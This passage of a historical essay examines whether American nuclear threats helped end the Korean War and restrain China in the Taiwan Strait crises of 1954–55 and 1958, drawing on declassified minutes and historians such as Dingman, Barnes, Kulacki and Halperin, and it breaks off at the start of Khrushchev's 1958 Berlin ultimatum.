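Truman came closest to a public nuclear threat by accident. After Chinese armies routed his forces in late November, he told reporters on the 30th that using the bomb had "always been" under active consideration and that the commander in the field would be in charge of its use. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, announced that he would fly to Washington, presumably to restrain him. Truman sent no bombers this time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended telling Attlee that the United States did not intend to use the bomb in Korea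 except to protect an evacuation or prevent a major military disaster. In January 1951 one of Truman's officials called the bomb America's "political ace". Acheson replied that it was a "political liability", because threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviets.

### Atomic bombs cross the Pacific, 1951

In April 1951 Truman went much further and decided to send bombers and complete atomic weapons across the Pacific. He told Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that he was responding to enemy aircraft parked wingtip to wingtip on airfields in Manchuria, Soviet submarines gathered at Vladivostok, and a large Soviet force that had moved south on Sakhalin. Dean arranged to transfer nine bombs to the air force, and they went to Guam. These were the first complete nuclear weapons the United States had sent abroad since 1945.

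Dingman finds that Truman's account was much more alarming than the intelligence reports of the time. Truman also had a domestic reason to act. He was about to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly challenged his decision to keep the war limited, and he needed the Joint Chiefs' support. Sending the bombs assured the Chiefs that he shared much of MacArthur's strategic thinking. It also strengthened the argument that Washington needed a field commander it could trust.

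In a speech on 11 April, Truman warned Moscow and Beijing that they would be "foolhardy" to widen the war. He did not mention the bombs. Eighteen members of Congress knew about them, but there is no good evidence that the Chinese leaders did. China then launched its largest ground offensive of the war so far.

The administration then added several hints. It sent more nuclear-capable aircraft west and gave MacArthur's successor, General Matthew Ridgway, qualified authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if a major air attack came from outside Korea. In June, American reconnaissance aircraft flew over Chinese airfields to collect target data. Charles Burton Marshall, a State Department planner, went to Hong Kong to reach people who could pass a message to Beijing. He told them that Chinese leaders should not mistake MacArthur's dismissal for weakness and that the United States could set their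 country's development back by decades. Marshall believed his warning reached Beijing, although nobody had told him about the bombs on Guam.

China's failures on the battlefield explain the timing of the call for armistice talks better than these signals do. According to Son (2024), in *The U.S. Decision Making Process and Lessons Learned from the Korean Armistice*, China decided on 30 May 1951 to negotiate while continuing to fight, after two offensives had failed with heavy losses. The Soviet delegate to the United Nations, Jacob Malik, called for talks on 23 June. His speech surprised Truman and his advisers, who had just brought the bombs home.

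The air attack on UN forces that Truman had warned about never came, so he may have deterred it. Dingman thinks the enemy's build-up may itself have been meant only as a deterrent, in which case there was no attack to deter. Later in the war, Acheson suggested to Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, that Moscow had wanted talks because it foresaw that the fighting might spread. Dingman reads this as a veiled claim that the atomic deployments had helped bring about the talks. If so, a Democratic secretary of state made a claim like Dulles's before Dulles did.

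### The quarrel over prisoners

By the spring of 1952 the negotiators had settled everything except what to do with prisoners of war. Barnes explains in *Ending the Korean War* that the UN Command held 47,000 Chinese and North Koreans who said they would violently resist going home. The Americans refused to force them, while the Communist side wanted every prisoner returned, which it understood the Geneva Convention to require. China also stood to be embarrassed, because many of the Chinese prisoners had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists captured them and now wanted to go to Taiwan.

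In the second half of 1952 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, was ready to give way because of the damage American bombing was doing to his country, but Mao Zedong was not, and Stalin sided with Mao. Wu argues in The Diplomat that Stalin wanted to keep the United States tied down in Asia by sacrificing Chinese and Korean lives. In August 1952 Stalin told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the North Koreans had "lost nothing, except for casualties". He added that the Americans were relying on the atom bomb and air power, and that these could not win a war.

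India proposed the compromise that eventually ended the war, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in a resolution on 3 December 1952. A commission of neutral states would take custody of the prisoners who did not want to go home. Representatives of the prisoners' governments could try to change their minds, and a political conference would take up the cases of those who still refused. Acheson fought the proposal until the Soviet foreign minister denounced it. He then supported it, believing that the Communist side would never accept it. China and North Korea rejected it within days.

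### Eisenhower's council discusses the bomb

Eisenhower considered nuclear weapons more usable than Truman had. According to the State Department's published minutes, he told the National Security Council on 11 February 1953 that it should consider using tactical atomic weapons around Kaesong, which he thought a good target for them. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not want to raise the idea with American allies yet.

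That same month General Mark Clark, who now commanded the UN forces, asked for atomic bombs and bombers in the Pacific. The Joint Chiefs turned him down and hid from him that there were no complete nuclear weapons near his command. They disagreed about whether such weapons would achieve much. The air force and navy thought nuclear bombing might be enough to make China accept reasonable terms. General Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, thought it would take a combined ground, sea and air campaign. In April Bradley said that the best solution for Korea was "to drag our feet".

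The council discussed nuclear options at seven meetings between February and May. At the 28 April meeting, Eisenhower described how he would run a bluff. The government could announce that he had authorised the transfer of atomic weapons to the armed forces, then leak signs that some were moving. An enemy intelligence officer would piece these together and think he had "pierced the screen". This is the clearest plan for a nuclear signal in the record of 1953, but Dingman finds no evidence that anyone carried it out.

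On 13 May Vice President Richard Nixon suggested that drastic action might be better now than later, when the Soviet Union would have more nuclear weapons. Eisenhower was not persuaded and said the United States "desperately" needed its European allies.

A week later the council considered a plan from the Joint Chiefs that included nuclear strikes on China. Eisenhower asked to have it recorded that this plan was the most likely to succeed if circumstances forced the United States into a larger war. The plan needed a year of preparation, and he did not order any to begin. According to the State Department's minutes, he was also anxious to keep the Joint Chiefs' report among the people in the room, which suggests he did not want Beijing to hear of it.

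### What Dulles told Nehru

Dulles missed this meeting because he was touring the Middle East and South Asia. On 21 May he met the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, whose government had diplomatic relations with Beijing. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (Dulles, 1953) records that Nehru urged an armistice because he feared that the fighting would otherwise spread. Dulles agreed, and said that if the talks collapsed, the United States would probably make "a stronger rather than a lesser military exertion", which might extend the area of conflict. He noted in brackets that he assumed Nehru would relay this. But he immediately told Nehru that only crazy people could think the United States wanted to prolong a war in which it had already suffered about 150,000 casualties.

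Nehru returned to the subject the next day and said that if the fighting intensified, it would be hard to know where it might end. He later brought up the remark about intensified operations again, and Dulles let the topic drop without comment.

So Dulles did intend to warn Beijing that the war might expand. He did not mention nuclear weapons on either day, and he passed up an easy chance to be clearer. Dingman considers the message milder than the one Marshall had taken to Hong Kong two years earlier, and thinks Dulles mainly wanted to win Nehru's support for the American terms on prisoners. According to Barnes, the Indian government later denied passing anything on.

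Defenders of the nuclear story also point to two messages. Clark wrote to the Communist commanders that the talks had reached their "last stage". In Moscow, Ambassador Charles Bohlen explained the final American terms to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov on 28 May, under instructions to avoid any indication of a threat. He told Molotov that if the talks failed, this would lead to a situation the United States was "most sincerely and earnestly attempting to avoid". Molotov listened seriously. On 3 June he replied that the outcome did not depend on the Soviet Union, but that the path to a successful conclusion "has been mapped out". *Threat of the Use of Nuclear Weapons Against China in Korean War*, a State Department memorandum (Read, 1965), reproduces the exchange.

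The order of events matters a great deal here.

| Date | Armistice talks and prisoners | American plans and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 1952 | The UN adopts the Indian resolution, and China and North Korea soon reject it | |
| 11 February 1953 | | Eisenhower suggests considering atomic weapons at Kaesong |
| 5 March | Stalin dies | |
| End of March | The Communist side agrees to exchange sick and wounded prisoners, and Zhou drops the demand that all the others go straight home | |
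| April | The exchange begins, and full talks resume | Eisenhower describes a possible nuclear bluff |
| Early May | The Communist side proposes a neutral commission, and Eisenhower decides to keep to the main Indian terms | |
| Mid-May | American negotiators offer harsher terms, and allies object | |
| 20 May | | The council considers the Joint Chiefs' plan |
| 21–22 May | | Dulles talks to Nehru |
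| Late May | The Americans present their final terms, which closely follow the Indian resolution | Clark sends his letter, and Bohlen sees Molotov |
| Early June | The two sides agree on prisoners | |
| 20 June | South Korea's release of 27,000 prisoners endangers the truce | Eisenhower approves sending nuclear components overseas, but nobody acts on it immediately |
| 27 July | The commanders sign the armistice | |

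Zhou's concession came more than seven weeks before Dulles spoke to Nehru. Until then, China had insisted that all prisoners go home. Zhou now accepted that some might refuse, that a neutral country could hold those who did, and that their fate could be decided after a ceasefire.

### How the historians read it

Edward Keefer, whose study of Eisenhower and the end of the war appeared in 1986, is one of the historians who take the nuclear threat most seriously. Dingman reports that Keefer explicitly linked Dulles's words in New Delhi to the council's decision of 20 May. Barnes places Keefer among those who credit Eisenhower with accepting the possibility of atomic war, which Truman could not accept.

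Rosemary Foot disagreed in an article published alongside Dingman's. As Barnes summarises them, Foot and Dingman both argue that any threats were at most implicit, may not have reached their intended recipients, and probably had no effect if they did. Both also say that the two sides had resolved the prisoner question before the supposed threats. This slightly overstates the case, because the Americans had yet to present their final terms when Dulles met Nehru, but the Communist side had already conceded the principle.

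The episode does poorly on the first of the five tests. The United States demanded that the Communist side accept the final terms on prisoners, and it warned of a larger war. But none of the known messages contained a nuclear threat, and Downes and Glaser leave Korea in 1953 off their list. Dingman adds that the council's decision of 20 May led to no action, so Dulles had no nuclear plan under way to signal.

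The evidence is somewhat stronger on the second test, whether the threat reached its target. Moscow certainly received Bohlen's message. Chinese leaders had also formed an impression of Eisenhower, whether or not Nehru told them anything. On 5 June Zhou said in an internal discussion that Eisenhower had begun "bluffing to scare people" as soon as he took office.

The same remark is evidence that the threat did not meet the third test, because it suggests that Zhou was not impressed. He thought America's allies would never agree to the use of nuclear weapons in Korea, because they feared a world war. Wu reports that Mao stepped up his attacks at the end of May and continued them until the armistice. On 28 July, the day after the signing, Mao told the Soviet ambassador that from a purely military point of view it would not have been bad to fight on for about another year.

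Neither man's words are conclusive. Zhou may have been feigning confidence, and Mao had reason to boast to an ally that had pressed him to stop. The attacks are better evidence. Mao might have wanted to improve his position before a ceasefire, but if he had expected atomic bombs should the talks fail, the attacks would have been a considerable risk.

### Other reasons for the armistice

On the fourth test, Stalin's death is the most important alternative explanation. He had ordered the war to continue as recently as the previous summer, and within a month of his death the Communist side had changed its position on prisoners. In Wu's account, Stalin's successors told Beijing to resume negotiations, and Mao obeyed reluctantly. William Stueck, whose histories of the war Barnes summarises, thinks the new Soviet leaders wanted a calmer world while they repaired the economy and fought over the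 succession. *Ending the Korean War*, an article in *International Security* that shares its title with Barnes's, argues more generally that wars can drag on until a change in a country's governing coalition makes a settlement possible. Both Washington and Moscow got new leaders in the first three months of 1953.

The strain of the war explains why a settlement appealed to China and North Korea. Military spending took 45.6 percent of China's budget in 1951. By 1952, American bombing had done enough damage to make Kim want peace, but he could not have it while Stalin and Mao disagreed. Clark's later attacks on irrigation dams caused massive floods, but Barnes judges that they had little military success. Son concludes that UN victories helped settle the ceasefire line in 1951, but that military pressure could not break the deadlock over prisoners.

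The Americans also made concessions, which are the subject of the fifth test. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the Assistant Secretary of State* (1953) records that Eisenhower decided at a White House lunch on 8 May to follow the Indian resolution on the neutral commission and on what would finally happen to prisoners who refused to go home. His negotiators nevertheless went further, demanding that Korean prisoners who refused repatriation be released immediately and Chinese ones after sixty days. The British were furious, and the Americans retreated. Their final terms kept all such prisoners in custody for ninety days and then referred their cases to the political conference. The United States still won the principle that mattered most to it, that no prisoner would be forced to go home. But by the time Bohlen saw Molotov, the remaining differences were small.

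### The case for an unspoken threat

The best case for Dulles does not depend on Nehru having delivered a message. Stephen Ambrose and Burton Kaufman, two historians whom Dingman cites, point out that Beijing already knew about the American arsenal and the possibility that Eisenhower might use it. Eisenhower was a famous general who had promised to do something about the war, and he and Dulles kept their intentions deliberately vague. In a 1952 article, Dulles had called for greater reliance on nuclear weapons. The Chinese could have inferred a threat from all this, in which case the leverage would have come from merely possessing the weapons, as Nitze believed it could.

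Barnes argues that Britain, Canada and other Commonwealth countries defied Acheson over the Indian resolution partly because they wanted a settlement before Eisenhower took office and, they feared, widened the war. If Barnes is right, fear of Eisenhower helped to end the war by pushing America's allies to support the terms that both sides later accepted.

Stalin's death and fear of escalation may also have worked together. The U.S. National Park Service history page *Waging Peace* says that the new Soviet leaders ruled out supporting a wider war, which weakened China's bargaining position. China would then have had more reason to worry about what Eisenhower might do, including using atomic bombs.

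This explanation fits the dates poorly, however. The American arsenal had been just as visible in 1951 and 1952, and the United States had sent atomic bombs to Guam, yet the prisoner question stayed deadlocked. China rejected the Indian resolution a month after Eisenhower's election and did not change its position during his first weeks in office. The real change followed Stalin's death, and the only earlier hint of a thaw came in late December 1952, when Moscow suggested that he might welcome a summit meeting.

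Barnes allows that the American warnings may have sped up an agreement that was already coming. That seems about right for the general warning of a larger war, since the final acceptance came within days of it. There is no comparable evidence for the nuclear element of the warnings. In no known Chinese or Soviet document does a leader make concessions on prisoners because he expects atomic bombs. Beijing may have inferred the danger without writing it down, but Zhou's talk of bluffing suggests that it discounted the threat.

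### The supposed lesson

Dulles and Eisenhower credited nuclear threats with the armistice without waiting for such evidence. Their account supported the administration's New Look strategy, which relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, and they soon applied it in the Taiwan Strait.

Eisenhower later told President Lyndon Johnson that he had sent Nehru a message in 1953 warning that the United States would use nuclear weapons against China if the war continued. He said he believed the message had played a decisive part in ending the fighting. The State Department searched its files and reported in March 1965, as Johnson was expanding the war in Vietnam, that it had found no documentary support for his account. In his memorandum, Read cited the conversations with Nehru and Molotov as the closest evidence available, since someone could conceivably have interpreted them as such a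 warning.

In History News Network's *Historian William I. Hitchcock schools policymakers*, Hitchcock calls the story a dangerous myth that gave later presidents false confidence in nuclear intimidation. Writing in 2017, after President Donald Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", he suspected that Trump had the example of 1953 in mind. The story has persisted since the documents were released, and in October 2024 the National Park Service still stated on its page that Nehru had passed word of a possible American nuclear threat to the Chinese.

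## The Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958

On 3 September 1954, just over a year after the Korean armistice, Chinese artillery began shelling Quemoy, a small island that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held close to the mainland. Eisenhower and Dulles believed that nuclear threats had ended the war in Korea, and within seven months of the first shelling they were publicly making new ones. The crisis died down in the spring of 1955 and returned in August 1958. Thomas Schelling later called it "the only time the United States really might have used nuclear weapons" since Nagasaki.

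The United States had nuclear weapons and China did not, although the Soviet Union might have retaliated on China's behalf. American officials were convinced afterward that their nuclear threats had restrained China. Kulacki (2020) argues in *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait* that the threats were neither necessary nor effective. His evidence of what Chinese leaders intended comes largely from Chinese and Soviet documents that the historian Shen Zhihua collected.

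### Why the islands mattered

After losing the civil war on the mainland in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek moved his government to Taiwan but kept troops on several groups of islands along the Chinese coast, most importantly the Dachens, Matsu and Quemoy. The Communists captured the much larger island of Hainan in the spring of 1950, but they lacked the ships and aircraft to take the rest. That summer, Truman responded to the war in Korea by ordering the US Seventh Fleet to protect Taiwan, and the Communists gave up preparing to invade it.

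Beijing wanted to stop Chiang's forces from using the islands to raid the mainland and attack shipping. Eisenhower had encouraged these raids since February 1953 to increase pressure on China during the Korean War. Mao also came to see the islands as a way to make the United States negotiate over Taiwan itself.

Chiang regarded the offshore islands as footholds for a return to the mainland. Morton Halperin, who wrote a secret study of the 1958 crisis for the Defense Department, adds that they were the only indisputably Chinese territory Chiang still had. They supported his claim to govern all of China, and his diplomats visited Quemoy before taking up posts abroad.

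The American interest was less direct. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that defending Taiwan did not require holding the islands. But Eisenhower feared that losing them would destroy the morale of Chiang's government, and Chiang increased that danger by putting many of his best soldiers there. He had more than 100,000 troops on the islands by 1958, when a senior American naval officer told Eisenhower that Chiang had deliberately "made Taiwan a hostage".

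### From the first shelling to the loss of the Dachens

In July 1954, during the Geneva conference on Korea and Indochina, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, suggested referring the tension in the strait to the United Nations. Mao considered Taiwan a domestic matter and blamed Zhou Enlai for not making this clear to Eden. Mao began a propaganda campaign that included an editorial in the *People's Daily* promising to liberate Taiwan.

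The military plan that Mao approved in August was much more modest. It began with the smaller northern islands and left out Taiwan, which Chinese commanders knew they could not reach. Bombarding Quemoy required few resources and let China answer the raids and draw attention to the dispute. But readers of the *People's Daily* in Washington could easily have taken the shelling for the start of an invasion.

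Dulles told Eisenhower that the shelling presented "a horrible dilemma". Neither man wanted to fight China over the islands or to see Chiang's government collapse. In December the United States signed a defence treaty with Chiang that did not cover the islands. Chinese ships and aircraft attacked the Dachens in January 1955, and American officials concluded that the Dachens would fall without American intervention. Eisenhower pressed Chiang to withdraw from them and promised in return to defend Quemoy and Matsu. He also asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to have the Chinese hold off while American forces helped with the evacuation.

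China gained the Dachens in February with conventional forces, weeks after Chiang had signed a treaty with the United States, the world's strongest nuclear power. The United States had made no nuclear threat to protect the islands.

### The nuclear statements of March 1955

By now American officials were watching the Chinese build roads, airfields and gun positions opposite Quemoy and Matsu. Dulles became convinced that China was preparing to attack Taiwan. On 6 March he told Eisenhower that the United States might have to use "atomic missiles", and Eisenhower agreed.

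In a radio address that week, Dulles said that American forces had powerful new precision weapons that could destroy military targets without endangering civilian centres. Vice President Nixon was blunter in Chicago on 17 March, saying that tactical atomic weapons were now conventional and that American forces would use them against any aggressor. Eisenhower made similar remarks at a press conference, and the *New York Times* explained that the armed forces could use the new battlefield weapons like bullets.

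These statements reflected real policy. On 11 March Eisenhower agreed to restore an earlier rule that, if fighting broke out, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The Joint Chiefs selected roads, railways and airfields along the coast from Ningbo to Guangzhou as targets. American commanders expected the Chinese to be ready to attack the islands in late April.

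In private, Dulles was less confident about sparing civilians. He told a senior senator that the planned weapons would produce practically no fallout, but a few weeks later he warned members of Congress that fallout might kill many thousands of Chinese. In a memorandum he drafted in April, he added that in some winds even people on Taiwan might be at risk.

The United States demanded that China not attack Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores, Quemoy or Matsu. By Sechser's rule, at least, this was a deterrent threat, because China could comply by leaving the situation as it was. The Americans did not threaten China with nuclear attack for continuing the bombardment. Their threat could therefore have made a difference only if China would otherwise have invaded.

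No invasion came. Dulles and Eisenhower decided to wait until after a conference of 29 Asian and African countries in Bandung, Indonesia, in April. Zhou told the delegates that nuclear threats could not frighten anyone determined to resist. On the last day he said that China did not want war with the United States and was willing to settle disputes peacefully. Dulles advised Eisenhower to welcome any ceasefire proposal, and the United States and China began talks in Geneva that summer.

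### Mao's letter to Khrushchev

A letter that Mao sent to Khrushchev on 5 March, before Dulles's broadcast, is the best evidence against reading Zhou's offer as a retreat under nuclear pressure, even though the offer came about five weeks after Nixon's speech. Khrushchev had asked where the campaign against the islands was heading.

Mao replied that China would need six months to a year to build the roads and airfields for an attack on Quemoy and Matsu, and three to four years to extend the railway. Even then, the decision to attack would depend on where American forces were. China would not attack Taiwan or the Pescadores while those forces remained in the area. But Mao did not want the strait to become calm, because tension over the islands was leading other governments to press the United States to negotiate.

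According to *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020), the journal version of the first half of Kulacki's study, Mao also told Khrushchev that he hoped to use the Bandung conference to create an opening for talks about Taiwan. He had therefore planned something like Zhou's offer before the Americans made their threats, which seriously weakens the claim that the threats produced the offer.

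Kulacki argues that the threats helped Mao by making other governments more anxious for the Americans to negotiate. This is plausible, but the threats can't explain all of the pressure to negotiate, since Eden had proposed taking the issue to the United Nations eight months earlier.

Mao's letter did name American forces as the reason he would not attack Taiwan and as a condition on any attack on the smaller islands. Kulacki takes him to mean conventional forces, but Mao did not distinguish between conventional and nuclear forces in the passages Kulacki quotes. The aircraft carrier *Midway*, one of the ships off the Chinese coast, had nuclear bombs aboard. Mao may also have sounded more cautious than he was, because he was writing to an ally who was worried about being drawn into a war. Still, the timetable he described matched the construction actually under way, and it is hard to see why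 China would have attacked in April 1955 without its airfields.

### The bombardment of 1958

The Geneva talks went fairly well at first. The American negotiator, Alexis Johnson, thought that his Chinese counterpart, Wang Bingnan, was close to accepting a joint statement renouncing the use of force. But in a January 1956 interview in *Life*, Dulles claimed that nuclear threats had worked against China in the Taiwan Strait as well as in Korea. Wang protested against what he considered blackmail, and discussion of the statement stalled. When Johnson left for another post in late 1957, Dulles replaced him with a more junior official, which the Chinese resented.

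In March 1958 Chinese leaders approved a plan to blockade Quemoy and Matsu with artillery and naval forces, hoping to make Chiang withdraw with as few casualties as possible. The plan ruled out engaging American forces. In July Chinese intelligence estimated that the United States would put off serious talks about Taiwan indefinitely. Mao decided to go ahead after fighting broke out in the Middle East that month.

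The bombardment began on the evening of 23 August, with some 40,000 shells. The gunners aimed first at a ceremony on Quemoy to welcome Chiang's defence minister. For the next two weeks, shelling and attacks by torpedo boats kept the Nationalists from landing any supplies.

The United States increased its military activity around Taiwan and sent Chiang landing craft, heavy artillery and Sidewinder air-to-air missiles. On 29 August, Eisenhower authorised American ships to escort supply convoys to within three miles of Quemoy. In his statement of 4 September, reprinted in *The Communist Threat in the Taiwan Area* (Dulles and Eisenhower, 1958), Dulles blamed the crisis on aggressive Chinese military action and pointed out that the Communists had never controlled Quemoy or Matsu. He then made it fairly clear to reporters that the United States would fight for Quemoy.

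This time the United States tried to deter China from invading Quemoy by warning it not to. When talks resumed in Warsaw on 15 September, the American ambassador also pressed for a ceasefire, which was compellence because China would have to stop shelling the island.

In 1958, Eisenhower and his officials did not repeat the public nuclear threats of 1955. Newspapers discussed the danger anyway, and Chinese leaders took it into account. But any American nuclear threat was at most implicit, and the nuclear side of the crisis consisted mainly of secret planning.

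### How close the planning came to use

Halperin's study is the main source on that planning. He worked for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does research for the American government, and had access to classified military files. RAND issued a summary in January 1966 and the full 691-page version that December. The government later released the full version with its nuclear passages removed.

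Daniel Ellsberg, who regarded nuclear threats as one way of using nuclear weapons, copied the full text of *The 1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis* (Halperin 1966) at the same time as the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that he leaked in 1971. He posted the study online in 2017, when few people noticed, and publicised it in 2021. According to Ellsberg's accompanying note, Christian Herter, Dulles's deputy and successor, said that those who lived through the Quemoy crisis regarded it as "the first serious nuclear crisis".

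General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a cabinet meeting in mid-August that American planes would begin by dropping bombs of 10 to 15 kilotons on airfields near Amoy, according to History News Network's *Eisenhower Advisers Discussed Using Nuclear Weapons in China*. The largest would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By early September Twining was proposing to drop bombs of 7 to 10 kilotons on five coastal airbases and explode them in the air to limit fallout.

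If this did not stop the Chinese, Twining saw no alternative to nuclear strikes as far north as Shanghai. *Risk of nuclear war over Taiwan in 1958* (Savage, 2021) quotes this and other passages that the government had censored. Twining thought these strikes would almost certainly bring nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and possibly against Okinawa, where the United States had bases. He said that if national policy was to defend the islands, the country had to accept the consequences.

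General Laurence Kuter, the air force commander in the Pacific, wanted permission to use nuclear weapons as soon as fighting began. He liked the idea of attacking only the airfields, partly because it might head off "some misguided humanitarian's intention" to fight with conventional bombs. He evidently expected civilians who opposed any use of nuclear weapons to accept the limited plan more readily.

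Eisenhower resisted. On 25 August he approved a directive on defending the islands but insisted that any nuclear strike would need a further decision from him. Four days later his officials removed the reference to atomic strikes. The Joint Chiefs told the Pacific commander that they did not expect to use atomic weapons even if China attacked the islands, and that he would need specific authority from the president to use them in a wider battle near Taiwan.

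The Chiefs kept pressing, and on 2 September they and Dulles agreed that American forces should begin with conventional weapons but would ultimately need nuclear ones against a determined assault. But Dulles also asked whether it was right to rely on nuclear weapons if world opinion was so hostile that the United States could not use them. The American ambassador in Tokyo had warned that Japan might demand the withdrawal of American troops. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, dismissed Japanese opposition as the work of Communists.

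On 6 September Eisenhower authorised the use of conventional forces if China launched a major assault on the islands, and again kept the decision on nuclear weapons for himself. Kulacki's conclusion that Eisenhower had ruled out nuclear weapons seems too strong. In one of the censored passages, Halperin reported a unanimous belief that the conventional response would have to be "quickly followed by nuclear strikes" unless China called off its attack. He also wrote in his summary that Eisenhower's words and memorandums left other officials in little doubt that the president was prepared to use nuclear weapons.

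Eisenhower would have found it difficult to keep to conventional weapons once fighting started. In an interview with the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Halperin said that American forces in the strait were trained and equipped only for nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs kept telling Eisenhower that they could fight for no more than a few hours without nuclear weapons. If he had ordered them to start conventionally, he would have had some time, but not much, to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

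Halperin overstates the danger when he says that only China's decision not to invade prevented a nuclear war. Eisenhower might have refused permission to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese documents indicate that China was not planning to invade. A successful blockade was a more realistic danger. If the convoys had failed, Eisenhower would have had to choose between losing the garrison, negotiating the islands away and widening the war, and Halperin lists tactical nuclear weapons among the ways to widen it.

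### The convoys and the ceasefire

The first convoy with an American escort reached Quemoy on 7 September without drawing fire. The Nationalists handled the landing so badly that the American commander on Taiwan proposed a pause, but they refused and sent another convoy the next day. Chinese gunners waited until it had been on the beach for two hours, then opened a barrage that kept the crews from unloading. For most of September the ships delivered very little, and American officials suspected that Chiang was not trying very hard, because he hoped to draw the United States into a war with China.

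Landings and airdrops improved in late September, and by 25 September officials in Washington had concluded that they could break the blockade without a negotiated settlement. Nationalist pilots with Sidewinder missiles were clearly defeating Communist pilots. On 6 October China announced a one-week ceasefire on condition that the Americans stop escorting convoys, which they did. After briefly resuming the bombardment, Beijing stopped firing on Quemoy's beaches and airfields on even-numbered days. It continued to shell the islands intermittently until 1979.

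The timing suggests that the resupply effort brought about the ceasefire. Kulacki draws the same conclusion from Shen's documents, which indicate that Beijing reduced the shelling once it saw that the Nationalists could supply the island indefinitely. In return, the Americans ended the escorts. Dulles also went to Taipei and persuaded Chiang to reduce the garrison slightly and declare that he would rely mainly on political means rather than force to regain the mainland.

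In Taipei, Dulles also argued against the tactical nuclear weapons he had praised in 1955. Chiang wanted to silence the Chinese guns for good and asked whether these weapons would do it. Dulles told him that any such weapon powerful enough to destroy the gun positions would have the force of the Hiroshima or Nagasaki bomb, and that using it at Quemoy would kill millions.

### The case that the threats worked

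Halperin gives the best summary of the American officials' view. He thinks China was testing whether the United States would defend Quemoy, and that China would have taken the islands if Washington had stood aside or forced Chiang to leave. He credits the United States with breaking the blockade and deterring the invasion that many officials expected. In his view, Chinese leaders learned that the United States was not the "paper tiger" they had called it.

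A good deal of evidence supports this. Chinese forces avoided American ships throughout and held their fire during the first escorted convoy. On 6 September Mao and Zhou assured the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that they did not intend to occupy the islands or attack Taiwan. But by then the crisis was two weeks old, Dulles had given his public warning, and they had a reason to lower expectations. Halperin thinks that Beijing began to play down its aims early so that it would lose less prestige if it failed.

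The Chinese plan of early 1958 relied on a blockade to make Chiang leave, and Mao had described a similar strategy in his 1955 letter. Halperin had no access to such documents and had to infer Chinese intentions from newspapers, broadcasts and American files. He thought, for instance, that Mao had almost certainly told Khrushchev about the operation when they met shortly before it. According to Kulacki, Mao had said nothing about it, and Khrushchev was upset.

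A weaker version of Halperin's argument still holds. China wanted the islands and saw American forces as the main obstacle to taking them, so the American commitment probably limited what Mao was willing to try. Nuclear weapons were part of the force behind that commitment, but nobody can say how much they contributed to Mao's caution. The evidence does not show that the public threats of 1955 stopped an attack, or that the secret nuclear plans of 1958 helped end the blockade.

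Kulacki also emphasizes Chinese leaders' willingness to suffer a nuclear attack. Zhou told Gromyko on 7 September that they had considered the possibility of American tactical nuclear strikes on Chinese cities and would not expect Soviet help if that happened. But Kulacki himself suggests that Mao and Zhou considered a nuclear attack very unlikely, because using the weapons would bring worldwide condemnation without deciding the war. If so, their willingness is less impressive than it sounds, because they mainly doubted that the United States would carry out the threat.

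### China's bomb and the Soviet alliance

On 15 January 1955, during the first crisis, Chinese leaders approved a programme to build nuclear weapons. The American statements of March cannot have caused this decision, because it came more than seven weeks earlier.

Kulacki (2016), in *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence*, traces China's decision to build a bomb to the Korean War. In 1950 fear of atomic attack was so strong among Chinese troops near the Korean border that their political commissar reported psychological problems in about a tenth of the force. General Lin Biao refused to command the intervention and warned that the new state could not survive nuclear strikes on its cities. In May 1952 Zhou Enlai and the senior generals debated whether to include building a bomb in the first five-year plan. Zhou doubted that China had the scientists or the resources, but many leaders wanted to try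 if a study showed it was possible.

Chinese leaders described their nuclear programme as a response to nuclear blackmail, and Kulacki reasonably concludes that American threats in Korea played a critical part. The discovery of uranium in south-western China also helps to explain why they went ahead in 1955, and a country of China's size might have wanted the bomb in any case. The programme took up most of China's research and development budget for the next three decades.

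The second crisis also drew a more explicit Soviet commitment to China. On 7 September 1958 Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union. On 19 September he added that anyone who used atomic weapons against China would immediately receive a reply "with these very means". Khrushchev sent the first letter only after Zhou had publicly offered to resume talks, which made it safer to send. Halperin nevertheless counts the promise among China's gains. American officials already believed that the Soviet Union would respond to nuclear strikes on the mainland.

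In private, the crisis damaged the alliance. Soviet leaders worried that China's provocation might get out of control and start a nuclear war. Gromyko was alarmed when Mao spoke of luring American troops deep into China, and thought Mao expected the Soviet Union to help destroy them there with nuclear weapons. But the Chinese interpreter remembered Mao saying that China would take full responsibility and leave the Soviet Union out of it. On 27 September the Soviet Central Committee thanked the Chinese for not expecting the Soviet Union to enter the war, but said it could not stand by if China suffered a nuclear attack.

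Several months later Khrushchev halted Soviet aid to China's nuclear and missile programmes, partly because of Mao's behaviour in the crisis. China continued alone and tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964.

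## Berlin and Cuba, 1958 to 1962

The Soviet Union also made nuclear threats in the 1950s, although its forces were much weaker than the American ones. Bulganin sent his letter about "rocket weapons" on 5 November 1956, as British and French troops were landing in Egypt to seize the Suez Canal, and Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire the next day. But the Soviet Union had few if any missiles that could reach London from its own territory, and Britain was under more pressure from investors selling the pound. Eisenhower, who opposed the invasion, would not help support the currency until Britain gave way. Khrushchev nevertheless came to believe that the threat had worked.

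### Khrushchev's demands over Berlin

On 27 November 1958, Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to take their troops out of West Berlin, which would become a demilitarised "free city". If they refused, he said he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and hand it control of the routes to the city. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, such a treaty would have cancelled the Western powers' right to keep troops in the city.

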